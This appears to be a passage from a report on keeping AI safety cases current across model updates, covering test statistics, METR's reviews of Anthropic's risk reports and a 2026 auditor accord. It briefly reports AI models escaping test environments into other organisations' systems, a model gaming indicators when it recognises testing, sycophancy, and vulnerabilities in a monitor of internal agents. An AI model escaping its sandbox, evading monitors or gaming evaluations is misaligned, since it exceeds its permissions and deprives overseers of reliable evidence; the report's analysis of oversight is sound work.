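*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), by Cârlan and colleagues, was the first full proposal for keeping such a case current for frontier models. Lee and colleagues describe it as a partly automated system that links the case's claims to live measurements and to the current state of the AI system, so that developers can revise the case consistently. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the system on a safety case about cyberattacks. Such a case might argue that a model is too weak to help much with an attack, and the argument could fail if the developer gave the same model better tools.

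The measurements are called safety performance indicators. Under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, each indicator has a threshold and is tied to a particular claim. According to *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024), the claim no longer holds if the indicator crosses its threshold. A claim can also fail while its indicator stays within its threshold.

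For the refund agent, one indicator could be the number of excessive refunds that customers receive. This is a lagging indicator because it records harm that has already happened. The number of excessive refunds that the server blocks is a leading indicator because it can rise before anyone loses money. UL 4600 does not accept lagging indicators alone.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, describe in most detail what should happen when something changes:

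1. While writing the case, the developer gives claims their indicators and thresholds, links them to the parts of the system they concern, and estimates what it would cost to replace the evidence.
2. If an indicator crosses its threshold or the developer changes the system, the affected claims reopen.
3. An impact analysis sorts the reopened claims into valid, invalid and uncertain.
4. The developer replaces the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, taking cost and danger into account when deciding where to start.
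5. The new results go into the case under a new version number, and the claims close again.

Suppose the refund agent's model normally attempts an excessive refund in 2 of every 10,000 conversations, and the threshold is 10. After a model update, the figure rises to 30. The server blocks every attempt, so the shop loses no money, but any claim in the safety case that such attempts are rare must be reviewed again. The shop's tests of how quickly staff respond to an alarm can stay in the safety case.

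Srivastava goes further and sets default rules for how much evidence remains valid after a change, based on how large the change is and how heavily the evidence relies on the changed part.

| Change | Tests of excessive refunds | Tests of customers' privacy | Drill: does monitoring catch a failure? | Drill: how fast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small edit to the system prompt | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
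| Minor change to the privacy control | Keep | Repeat | Keep | Keep |
| Minor model update | Repeat | Review | Keep | Keep |
| Major model update | Discard | Repeat | Review | Keep |

When a test needs to be repeated, the old result can support the system's existing use until a deadline, but it can't justify giving the agent more authority. This arrangement is much like a condition of class.

The first row is the weak point. In July 2025, three short instructions were enough to make Grok produce antisemitic posts, and someone could easily have recorded them as a small edit. OpenAI might well have classed its April 2025 update to GPT-4o as minor. These defaults bring back the problem of judging a change by its size, although the shop can choose stricter ones.

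The last row may be too cautious. If the server really ignores what the model writes, a new model shouldn't affect the server's tests much. But a more capable model might find a way around the server, which would be a good reason to repeat the tests.

### Evidence that survives a new model

Formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets a precise requirement, can provide much stronger evidence than a test. Abeywickrama and colleagues apply it to a hypothetical robot that patrols a nuclear store. A safety controller slows the robot when radiation passes one level and stops it at a higher one. The team used software to check the controller's design in all 209 states it can reach. They also wrote a tool that repeats some of these checks and redraws the safety argument whenever an engineer saves a changed requirement.

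Nobody can check a large language model in this way, because it has far too many states and no precise specification. But a developer can put a simpler component around it. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend having a monitor watch the AI controller of a car or drone and hand over to a verified backup if the AI does something unsafe. The shop's refund server does a similar job.

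A safety case is probably easiest to keep current when its most important claims depend on a small component that seldom changes, because the developer can then replace the model and keep much of the strongest evidence. This works for refund limits and no-go zones, which an engineer can define exactly. It wouldn't have helped with GPT-4o's sycophancy, since nobody can write an exact rule that separates flattery from encouragement.

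### Trials so far

Lee and colleagues applied their method to a government pilot in which GPT-4o replaced one of the two people who score suppliers' bids. There are no correct scores to compare with, so in the safety case they argued only that the new process was no worse than the old one. On 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between the two reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two humans, both below the 5% limit.

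This is weak evidence. If the percentages are shares of the bids, the difference is less than half a bid. The AI and the human could also agree and both be wrong. The pilot didn't include an update, so it didn't test whether anyone could keep the case current.

The same paper proposes a "continuous-evolution pattern" for updates, whose main claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a particular update. To support that claim, the developer shows that staff followed a change procedure and could have restored the old version, that tests found no statistically significant loss of safety, and that the indicators stayed within their limits. Lee and colleagues did not try this pattern on the bidding system.

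*Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry* (Levy and Berger, 2026) deals with agents that office workers build for themselves. In the legal department of a large aerospace company, somebody asked how staff would find out if their agent stopped working properly, and nobody could answer. Levy and Berger then built an AI auditor that works out what an agent depends on and whether the agent is ready for use. The auditor reached the expected conclusion in all six of their scenarios, including two where it correctly reported that it couldn't verify something. But Levy and Berger wrote the scenarios and the expected answers themselves, and they have not yet measured how many real faults the auditor would miss.

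The wider literature has the same gap. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies and found many prototypes but few evaluations in realistic use. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies, of which at most 10% linked safety claims to monitoring and decisions after deployment. None of the proposals described here has been used to keep a frontier model's safety case current through a series of real updates.

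### How many tests an update needs

Under the continuous-evolution pattern, an update can pass if tests show no statistically significant loss of safety. A test with few trials will rarely show such a loss, even if the new version is considerably worse.

The simplest calculation is for a test without any failures. If a system fails with probability p, the chance that it passes n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, known as the 95% upper bound. It is roughly 3 divided by n. According to Srivastava, 29 clean trials put the bound just below 10%, 299 put it below 1%, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%. (The 6% for 60 refund attempts comes from a slightly stricter, two-sided calculation.)

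If 3,000 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%. A single failure would raise it to about 0.16%, and the developer would need around 4,740 trials in total, with no further failures, to get back to 0.1%. Even at that rate, if 500 million people each had one conversation a week, up to 500,000 conversations a week could go wrong.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Suppose the developer writes 30 questions and rewords each one 100 times. If all the versions of a question pass or fail together, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 30 independent ones, and the upper bound is 9.5%.

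Comparing two versions takes more work, because both results are uncertain. The developer needs about 2,300 trials of each version to tell a failure rate of 1% from one of 2%, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference and the usual 5% significance level. Smaller differences take far more trials.

| Failure rates to tell apart | Trials of each version | Trials a year at one update a week |
|---|---|---|
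| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 120,000 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 23,500 | 1.2 million |
| 1% and 1.1% | 163,000 | 8.5 million |

The yearly figures assume that the developer can reuse last week's results for the old version. If it changes the test questions, it has to run both versions, and the totals double. The figures also cover only one claim, and a safety case may contain dozens.

The cost of this testing depends mostly on whether software or experts mark the answers. If software marks them and each trial costs 10 cents, the first row comes to about $12,000 a year. If an expert needs ten minutes per answer, the same row takes about 380 hours a week, or roughly ten full-time experts for one claim. A developer could pay for software-marked tests after every update, but expert marking is realistic only for the most serious dangers or for fewer updates.

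Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Even if no update changed anything, chance would make the new version look significantly worse in 2.5% of tests. With weekly updates, that is about 1.3 false alarms a year for each claim, or 13 for ten claims. A developer that gets used to false alarms may start to ignore real alarms. The test would also miss one in five updates that doubled the failure rate from 1% to 2%.

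The developer can reduce the work by giving both versions the same prompts and looking only at those where one fails and the other doesn't. In the most favourable case, where the new version repeats all the old failures and adds an equal number of new ones, about 800 prompts are enough to tell a 1% failure rate from a 2% one. If the two versions fail on unrelated prompts, this method needs almost as many prompts as testing them separately. The developer can also skip claims that the update doesn't affect, if it knows which these are.

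### Small losses that add up

As with the X-ray software, comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a steady decline in performance. Suppose a model's failure rate starts at 1% and every weekly update adds 0.05 percentage points. With 2,300 trials of each version, a weekly comparison has about a 4% chance of raising an alarm, compared with 2.5% if nothing had changed. Nearly every update passes, and after a year the failure rate is 3.6%.

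Comparing the system with its original version would work much better. By the twentieth update, the failure rate has reached 2%, and the same 2,300 trials have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Medical statisticians call this kind of decline "bio-creep". *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) explains that errors from repeated approval tests can accumulate until the tests no longer prevent a gradual loss of performance. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) tested several approval rules in a simulation. The manufacturer alternated between worsening two measures of performance, so each new model looked acceptable compared with the previous one. Eventually it submitted models that were strictly worse than earlier ones. A rule that compared each model only with the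 most recently approved one consistently let this happen, while two rules that required each model to be acceptable compared with all the earlier approved models kept the decline under control.

The FDA's advice to also compare each version with the original is harder to apply to a chatbot, because after a year or two people may use the new version for tasks that the original couldn't do. If the safety case sets a fixed limit, such as a failure rate below 2%, the developer can apply it to every version, including those that can't be usefully compared with an earlier one.

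### Hidden dependencies

Repeating only the affected tests saves money if the developer knows which tests are affected. For AI models, this is often unclear. Emergent misalignment, for example, would undermine claims that seem unrelated to the new training data.

Safeguards can depend on each other as well. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns against pooling evidence without considering whether a common cause could make several parts fail together. For example, suppose one filter misses 10% of dangerous requests and a second misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, 2% of dangerous requests get past both, but if both filters run on the same model and share its blind spots, as many as 10% could. An update to that model could weaken both filters at once, even though the safety case lists them as separate evidence.

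The safest approach is to assume that any change to the weights affects every claim about the model's behaviour, but it is also the most expensive, as the yearly totals show. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite a survey by Cârlan and Gallina, which found that existing methods tend to overestimate how far a change reaches. *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change* (2014) proposed software to highlight some of the effects of a change, but *Towards Assurance Closure in AI-Native Large-Scale Agile Software Development* (2026) still lists automatic identification of the affected claims and evidence as a gap.

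*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) offers a more practical reply, which is to release an update to a few systems first when its full effects are hard to determine. The refund agent's new model could handle 1% of tickets for a week while the old one handled the rest. This would reveal many unexpected side effects before they did much harm. Like monitoring, this approach is less suitable for dangers such as biological weapons.

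### Hazards without an indicator

Like limits agreed in advance, indicators only cover hazards that somebody has already thought of. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, an indicator based on users' approval might even have improved. A model that recognises when it is being tested could also keep some indicators low without being any safer.

Ratiu and colleagues, who include engineers at Volkswagen companies, accept that perhaps no set of indicators is sufficient for a complex system in a changing environment. They propose further indicators, called meta-SPIs, to check whether the first ones work. One raises an alarm if a serious loss occurs without a warning from any lower-level indicator. Another raises an alarm if the indicator for a broad claim crosses its threshold while the indicators for the narrower claims beneath it stay within theirs.

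A meta-SPI would have been useful to OpenAI. A broad indicator, such as the share of conversations that independent readers found harmful, might have worsened while the maths, coding and safety scores stayed good. That mismatch alone would have shown that the safety case lacked a claim. But meta-SPIs are better at preventing harm from recurring than at preventing it the first time. The readers would have needed to see real conversations, so some users would already have received the harmful replies.

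### Authors who want the answer to be yes

The developer usually writes the safety case and also wants to release the system. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that UL 4600 gives whoever writes the safety case some latitude in defining "safe". Lee and colleagues found that many AI safety cases include the claim that a system is no worse than some alternative, without establishing whether the alternative is safe.

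The developer may also decide when to revise the case. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of frontier developers' safety policies, gives an example in which a promise that the safety case "will be updated" through adversarial testing became a statement that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary". Under the second wording, a developer could leave a case unchanged after a large update to the system without breaking its policy.

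Some of these problems are easy to fix. Srivastava requires the developer to set thresholds before testing and to treat a claim without enough evidence as unresolved rather than safe. For serious harms, the evidence can't come only from the team that built the system, and someone other than the product's owner has to approve its use. The highest of Srivastava's four levels of independence requires an outside party with no commercial dependence on the result. A classification society paid by the shipowner might not qualify. Publishing the safety case, as Anthropic does with its risk reports, also lets outsiders point out what is missing.

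Outside reviewers need time to read an updated safety case. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) mentions a safety case for monitoring traffic on airport surfaces that ran to 200 pages while still preliminary. No reviewer could study a document of that length properly after every weekly update. A list of the reopened claims, with the old and new evidence for each, would be much easier to review, though the reviewer should sometimes check claims the developer left closed.

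Developers may use AI to keep up with the paperwork, and *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) warns that AI tools may then select, summarise or even produce the evidence about an AI system. If a new model summarises its own test failures, a flaw in the model could affect both the failures and the summary. Levy and Berger make a similar point about their own auditor, which runs on a language model and so can be silently updated, like the agents it checks. Using a different company's model would reduce this risk, but an examiner would still need to read a sample of the original test conversations.

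## Anthropic's risk reports and METR's reviews of them

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes a risk report every few months that serves much the same purpose as a safety case. In 2026 it let METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, review several sections of these reports. The reviews resemble a ship's periodic surveys because an outsider conducts them repeatedly. But METR issues no certificate that it could suspend if it found problems.

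### When Anthropic has to report

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the timetable for the risk reports. The policy is voluntary and covers catastrophic risks, and its current version took effect on 8 July. Reports are scheduled by date rather than by the release of new models, but two kinds of event require an extra analysis between reports.

| Event | What Anthropic must publish | When |
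|---|---|---|
| Time passes | A full risk report | Every three to six months |
| Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed | An analysis of that model's risks | On release |
| Anthropic decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research | An analysis of that model's risks | Within 30 days of the decision |

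Anthropic itself decides what counts as "significantly" more capable or riskier. An update like OpenAI's to GPT-4o in April 2025 would probably not have required an extra analysis, because the new version was more sycophantic rather than more capable.

A full report covers the riskier internal models and every model in public use on a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic has to describe its tests and safeguards, estimate the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. It must also disclose noteworthy changes to its safeguards since the last report and review any decisions to start using riskier models internally. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, who oversees the policy, approve the report.

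The policy requires outside review only if the report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic's leaders decide whether each condition is met, although its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also ask for a review. The reviewer must have no financial interest in Anthropic, receives an almost complete copy of the report, and has 30 days to comment publicly.

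Anthropic crosses the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also does so if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain, so doubling the rate would produce an 81-fold gain in a year. The normal rate is the fastest that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the research.

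### METR's reviews before November

In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that dealt with automated research. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small survey of its own staff and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR recommended a larger survey with better questions and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

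The terms of METR's later reviews varied a good deal.

| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR had to work with | Anthropic's power over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research, before release | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit it; METR approved the final version |
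| 20 October | August report: misaligned models | The internal version of the report | Could redact any part or veto publication |
| 5 November | August report: automated research | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

Anthropic did not use its veto in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they did not change their conclusions. Still, a veto is hard to reconcile with the policy's rules for required reviews, which let a reviewer publish freely as long as it protects confidential information. METR therefore had weaker rights in this voluntary review than it would have had in a required one.

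METR's access was already growing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace and company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic acknowledged in the public version of its August report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less definite in private, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative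 than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it fell right on the threshold. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If Anthropic had reached that conclusion in August and redacted the report heavily, its policy would have required an outside review with comments due in 30 days. METR's review came out on 5 November, more than two months after the report.

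### How METR estimated the pace of research

METR published a broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to the unreleased models, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

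Those scores went into Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR estimated that the index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

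Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased internal models, dated from when most employees could use them, makes a lasting acceleration look more likely.

Most of the METR team concluded that, on clearly defined tasks, Anthropic's models were probably getting better at roughly double the pace of the period between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

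That guess is the weakest part of the assessment. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave these polls little weight, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the training run.

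METR's result does not settle whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, even though both involve a factor of two. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, whereas METR's baseline may have been an unusually slow period for Anthropic. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, nevertheless concluded from the two documents together that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

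### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny says the redacted material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most worrying finding in the assessment, and outsiders can't examine the analysis behind it.

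METR kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but METR acknowledged that they have to rely on its judgment more than is ideal.

Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the details could help other developers speed up their AI research. This concern is reasonable, because that would worsen the problem METR was studying. But the details are also commercially valuable to Anthropic, and an outsider can't tell whether a given redaction protects the public or the company.

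When the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions in November, Anthropic refused to provide the missing information. In its reply, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), Anthropic conceded that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and said that it broadly agreed with METR's conclusions. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the full report. A less drastic remedy would be to let a second evaluator see the same evidence in confidence and publish only whether it agreed.

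### What crossing the threshold requires

Cotra reports that in the week of METR's assessment, Anthropic told investors it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The statement was in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the American public. Under the policy, expecting a doubled rate of progress is enough to meet the threshold, even if Anthropic hasn't yet observed one.

Crossing the threshold commits Anthropic to pursue relevant goals in its public safety roadmap, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. These goals include much stronger security and comprehensive records of the company's internal AI development, but Anthropic describes them as "no hard commitments". The company doesn't have to stop training or selling models when it crosses the threshold.

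It also makes outside review compulsory for the next heavily redacted report, though even this is slightly uncertain. The rule applies when a report covers a model that crosses the threshold, and if Anthropic crossed it based on expectations alone, it could argue that no existing model had done so.

A ship surveyor in METR's position would have had much more power. The surveyor who found the crack beside the *Linnet*'s hatch could impose a condition of class with a deadline. In May, METR could recommend a better staff survey, but it could not require one by 31 July or stop Anthropic from relying on the old results in the meantime. A surveyor also has more leverage over access. Midway through the autumn assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. If a shipowner refused to let a surveyor finish an annual survey, the ship's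 class would be suspended automatically once the survey's deadline passed.

### Are such reviews worth having?

The best argument for METR's reviews is that they found things no outsider could have found. Only someone who had read both the public and private versions of the August report could notice that Anthropic was more confident in the public one, and the evidence for a lasting acceleration depended heavily on models that Anthropic had not released. METR could examine evidence that the public could not, much as a ship surveyor can inspect the tanks as well as read the certificate.

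The reviews were also quick. METR published the autumn assessment a week after it finished work at Anthropic and completed its tests of Mythos 5.1 before the model's release. A statutory regulator might have needed years to hire suitable staff and get the same data. Because neither side had to follow a fixed procedure, they could widen METR's access as they went along.

The reviews are less reassuring as a permanent arrangement. Anthropic can end METR's access, and METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. METR is not paid, which makes it more independent than a classification society in one respect. But it has only a few frontier developers to study, so losing one would matter more to METR than losing one shipowner would to a society. METR also disclosed that a member of the team had received a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the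 company and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

Evaluators also have few agreed standards to apply. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If so, more access would help METR form a better opinion but would not give it a firm standard to certify against.

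Anthropic wrote the standards that exist and can rewrite them. Its board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026. Two of them revised the threshold for automated research, the second a week before 15 July, the date of the models in METR's review. In the July revision, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the threshold as crossed if AI was only making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The clarification is sensible, and Anthropic published its reasons, but it shows that the company controls the test.

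In an earlier case, in 2024, Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains that the longer interval was meant to avoid rushed, lower-quality tests. IACS likewise relaxed a suspension rule after auditors caught its members breaking it. In both cases the new rule may well have been better, but the organisation that wrote it had failed to comply with the old one.

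The February rewrite made a larger change. Anthropic had previously committed to keep its models' risks at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, and it now makes that commitment only in limited circumstances. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite took "significant responsibility" for the change and argued that it would probably reduce risk, partly because the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. Even if the change does reduce risk, customers who relied on the 2024 policy had no say in it.

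### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI ties its assessments more closely to releases. The April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework called for a report on a frontier model's capabilities before deployment, and for outside evaluation where OpenAI considered it warranted and feasible. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework called for regular tests against capability thresholds, and for a safety review before release if a model reached one. It largely left the company to decide how to use outside experts. Assessing each release can catch a dangerous model sooner than reporting every three to six months, but a fixed schedule also forces a company to look at the models it uses only internally.

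METR has run pilot risk assessments with both companies, as well as with Meta and Amazon. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those affecting the system in use. METR has not verified the fixes, whereas a ship surveyor would have to verify repairs before clearing a condition of class.

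## Outside auditors for AI companies: the 2026 White House accord and rival proposals

METR could study Anthropic's research only because Anthropic gave METR's staff access. In September 2026, six American AI companies promised to bring in outside auditors routinely. The promise is voluntary and doesn't specify who the auditors will be, how much they will see or whether they will return after a system is updated. Researchers, insurers and members of Congress have proposed other arrangements, some much stricter.

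### The accord and its deadlines

President Trump and six executives signed the two-page accord on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

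Trump published the accord as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", using his preferred term for AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. But Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the signed text is titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Musk signed for xAI, but the White House now lists SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026.

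The accord asks each company for four things, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well they are aligned, during both training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
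2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator that assesses the same controls from outside.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

Incidents during AI testing prompted the part about hacking. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment and into other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own.

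The accord contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) gives the timetable in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| A contract with an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
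| A public plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards of its own for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A first compliance review by independent directors, if possible | 31 January 2027 |

A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it has any standards for the auditor to apply. The auditor could comment on a draft during that month, but it would then be auditing the company against rules it had helped write. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has examined anything. It could then confirm that the team, the auditor and the standards exist, but not that any of them work. The meeting itself is only a goal, since the companies "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

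### Auditing the controls or the model

Under the accord, the outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". This is narrower than judging whether a model is safe. OpenAI could have passed such an audit in April 2025, because its release tests for GPT-4o worked as intended but didn't cover sycophancy.

Such an audit would have been more useful to xAI before July 2025, when a code update restored Grok's old instructions. An auditor who had asked for the test records for a few recent code changes might well have found that some had not been tested.

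The White House's December statement describes the job more broadly, as monitoring "model safety". If the companies take this literally, their auditors will need to test models themselves rather than work mostly from records and interviews, as the accord's wording would allow.

Testing a model gives the most direct evidence of its dangerous capabilities, but that evidence can go out of date with the next version. Findings about a company's procedures last longer, because the company can release many updates under the same procedure, but they have the same weakness as audits of car makers under UN Regulation 156.

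An auditor who reviews a company's procedures should at least check that the company follows them. Suppose a developer released 50 updates last year and skipped its own safety checks on five of them. An auditor who picked ten updates at random and traced them through the company's records would have a 69% chance of finding at least one of the five. With 20 updates, the chance rises to 93%. Tracing updates is far cheaper than retesting 50 versions of a model, but it requires a complete list of updates, including changes to prompts, filters and routing that the company may not have recorded as updates.

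### What the companies can decide for themselves

A company could comply with the accord by paying two consultants to read its policies for two weeks, or by letting a dozen specialists test its unreleased models for six months with the safeguards switched off. In either case, it could truthfully announce that an independent auditor had assessed its controls.

Auditors' access will probably matter more than anything else. *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the models were involved in a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Auditors who saw only official procedures would be unlikely to hear about such concerns. They would need to talk to staff without a manager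 choosing whom they met.

The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The December timetable also didn't set how often the audits must be repeated. An auditor that starts in February 2027 and reports in October could meet every deadline set so far, even if customers had by then stopped using most of the versions it examined.

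The largest gap concerns updates. The internal controls are supposed to operate during deployment, so they should cover a model that the company retrains after release. But none of the published commitments requires a company to bring back the outside auditor after an update, however large. A company could add this requirement to its contract with the auditor, but it would have to define which updates count without guidance from the accord.

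The accord also has no penalties. Mascellino confirms that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". Trump also told reporters that the models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into" them. That is fair, though METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outsiders can do it if the company cooperates. When asked about misuse, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with it. Duball noticed that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for misleading their customers and would be a natural choice to pursue a company that broke a public promise.

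Courts may put some pressure on AI companies in the meantime. OpenAI faces a class action over the Hugging Face hack, and the plaintiffs argue that the company can't escape liability by saying its AI acted autonomously. Anthropic has warned potential investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, thinks that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers will reduce the risks. Londono (2026) is more favourable to the accord. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, he calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards self-regulation but accepts that it leaves questions unanswered.

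Self-regulation has the practical advantage of speed. The companies agreed to hire auditors within about three months of signing and to meet regularly to update their standards, and they can change the arrangements quickly if the first audits turn out badly. Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start". Whether it becomes more than that depends on the companies' willingness to tighten the rules voluntarily.

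### Who checks the auditors

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, gives the most detailed criticism of the accord's auditing provisions. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as the article discloses. Desai objects that the accord does not specify who is qualified to assess an AI company, what independence requires or how auditors should handle conflicts of interest.

Desai describes a firm that helps a developer design its safety controls, later assesses them within a narrow scope and writes a favourable report. The firm has reviewed its own work, and customers may take the report as approval of the whole system, even though nobody has lied. Desai recommends that assessors disclose their commercial relationships before they begin, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. Their reports should also state what the assessment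 left out.

Desai suggests accreditation, in which a separate body confirms that an assessor is competent and impartial, as part of the remedy. Schellman can already advertise accreditation, so it would face less competition if the companies agreed to hire only accredited firms, and a specialist nonprofit such as METR might not qualify. This is a reason to examine the details of any accreditation rule, but it doesn't weaken the basic objection, which anyone can confirm by reading the accord. Most of Desai's other recommendations would also bind Schellman.

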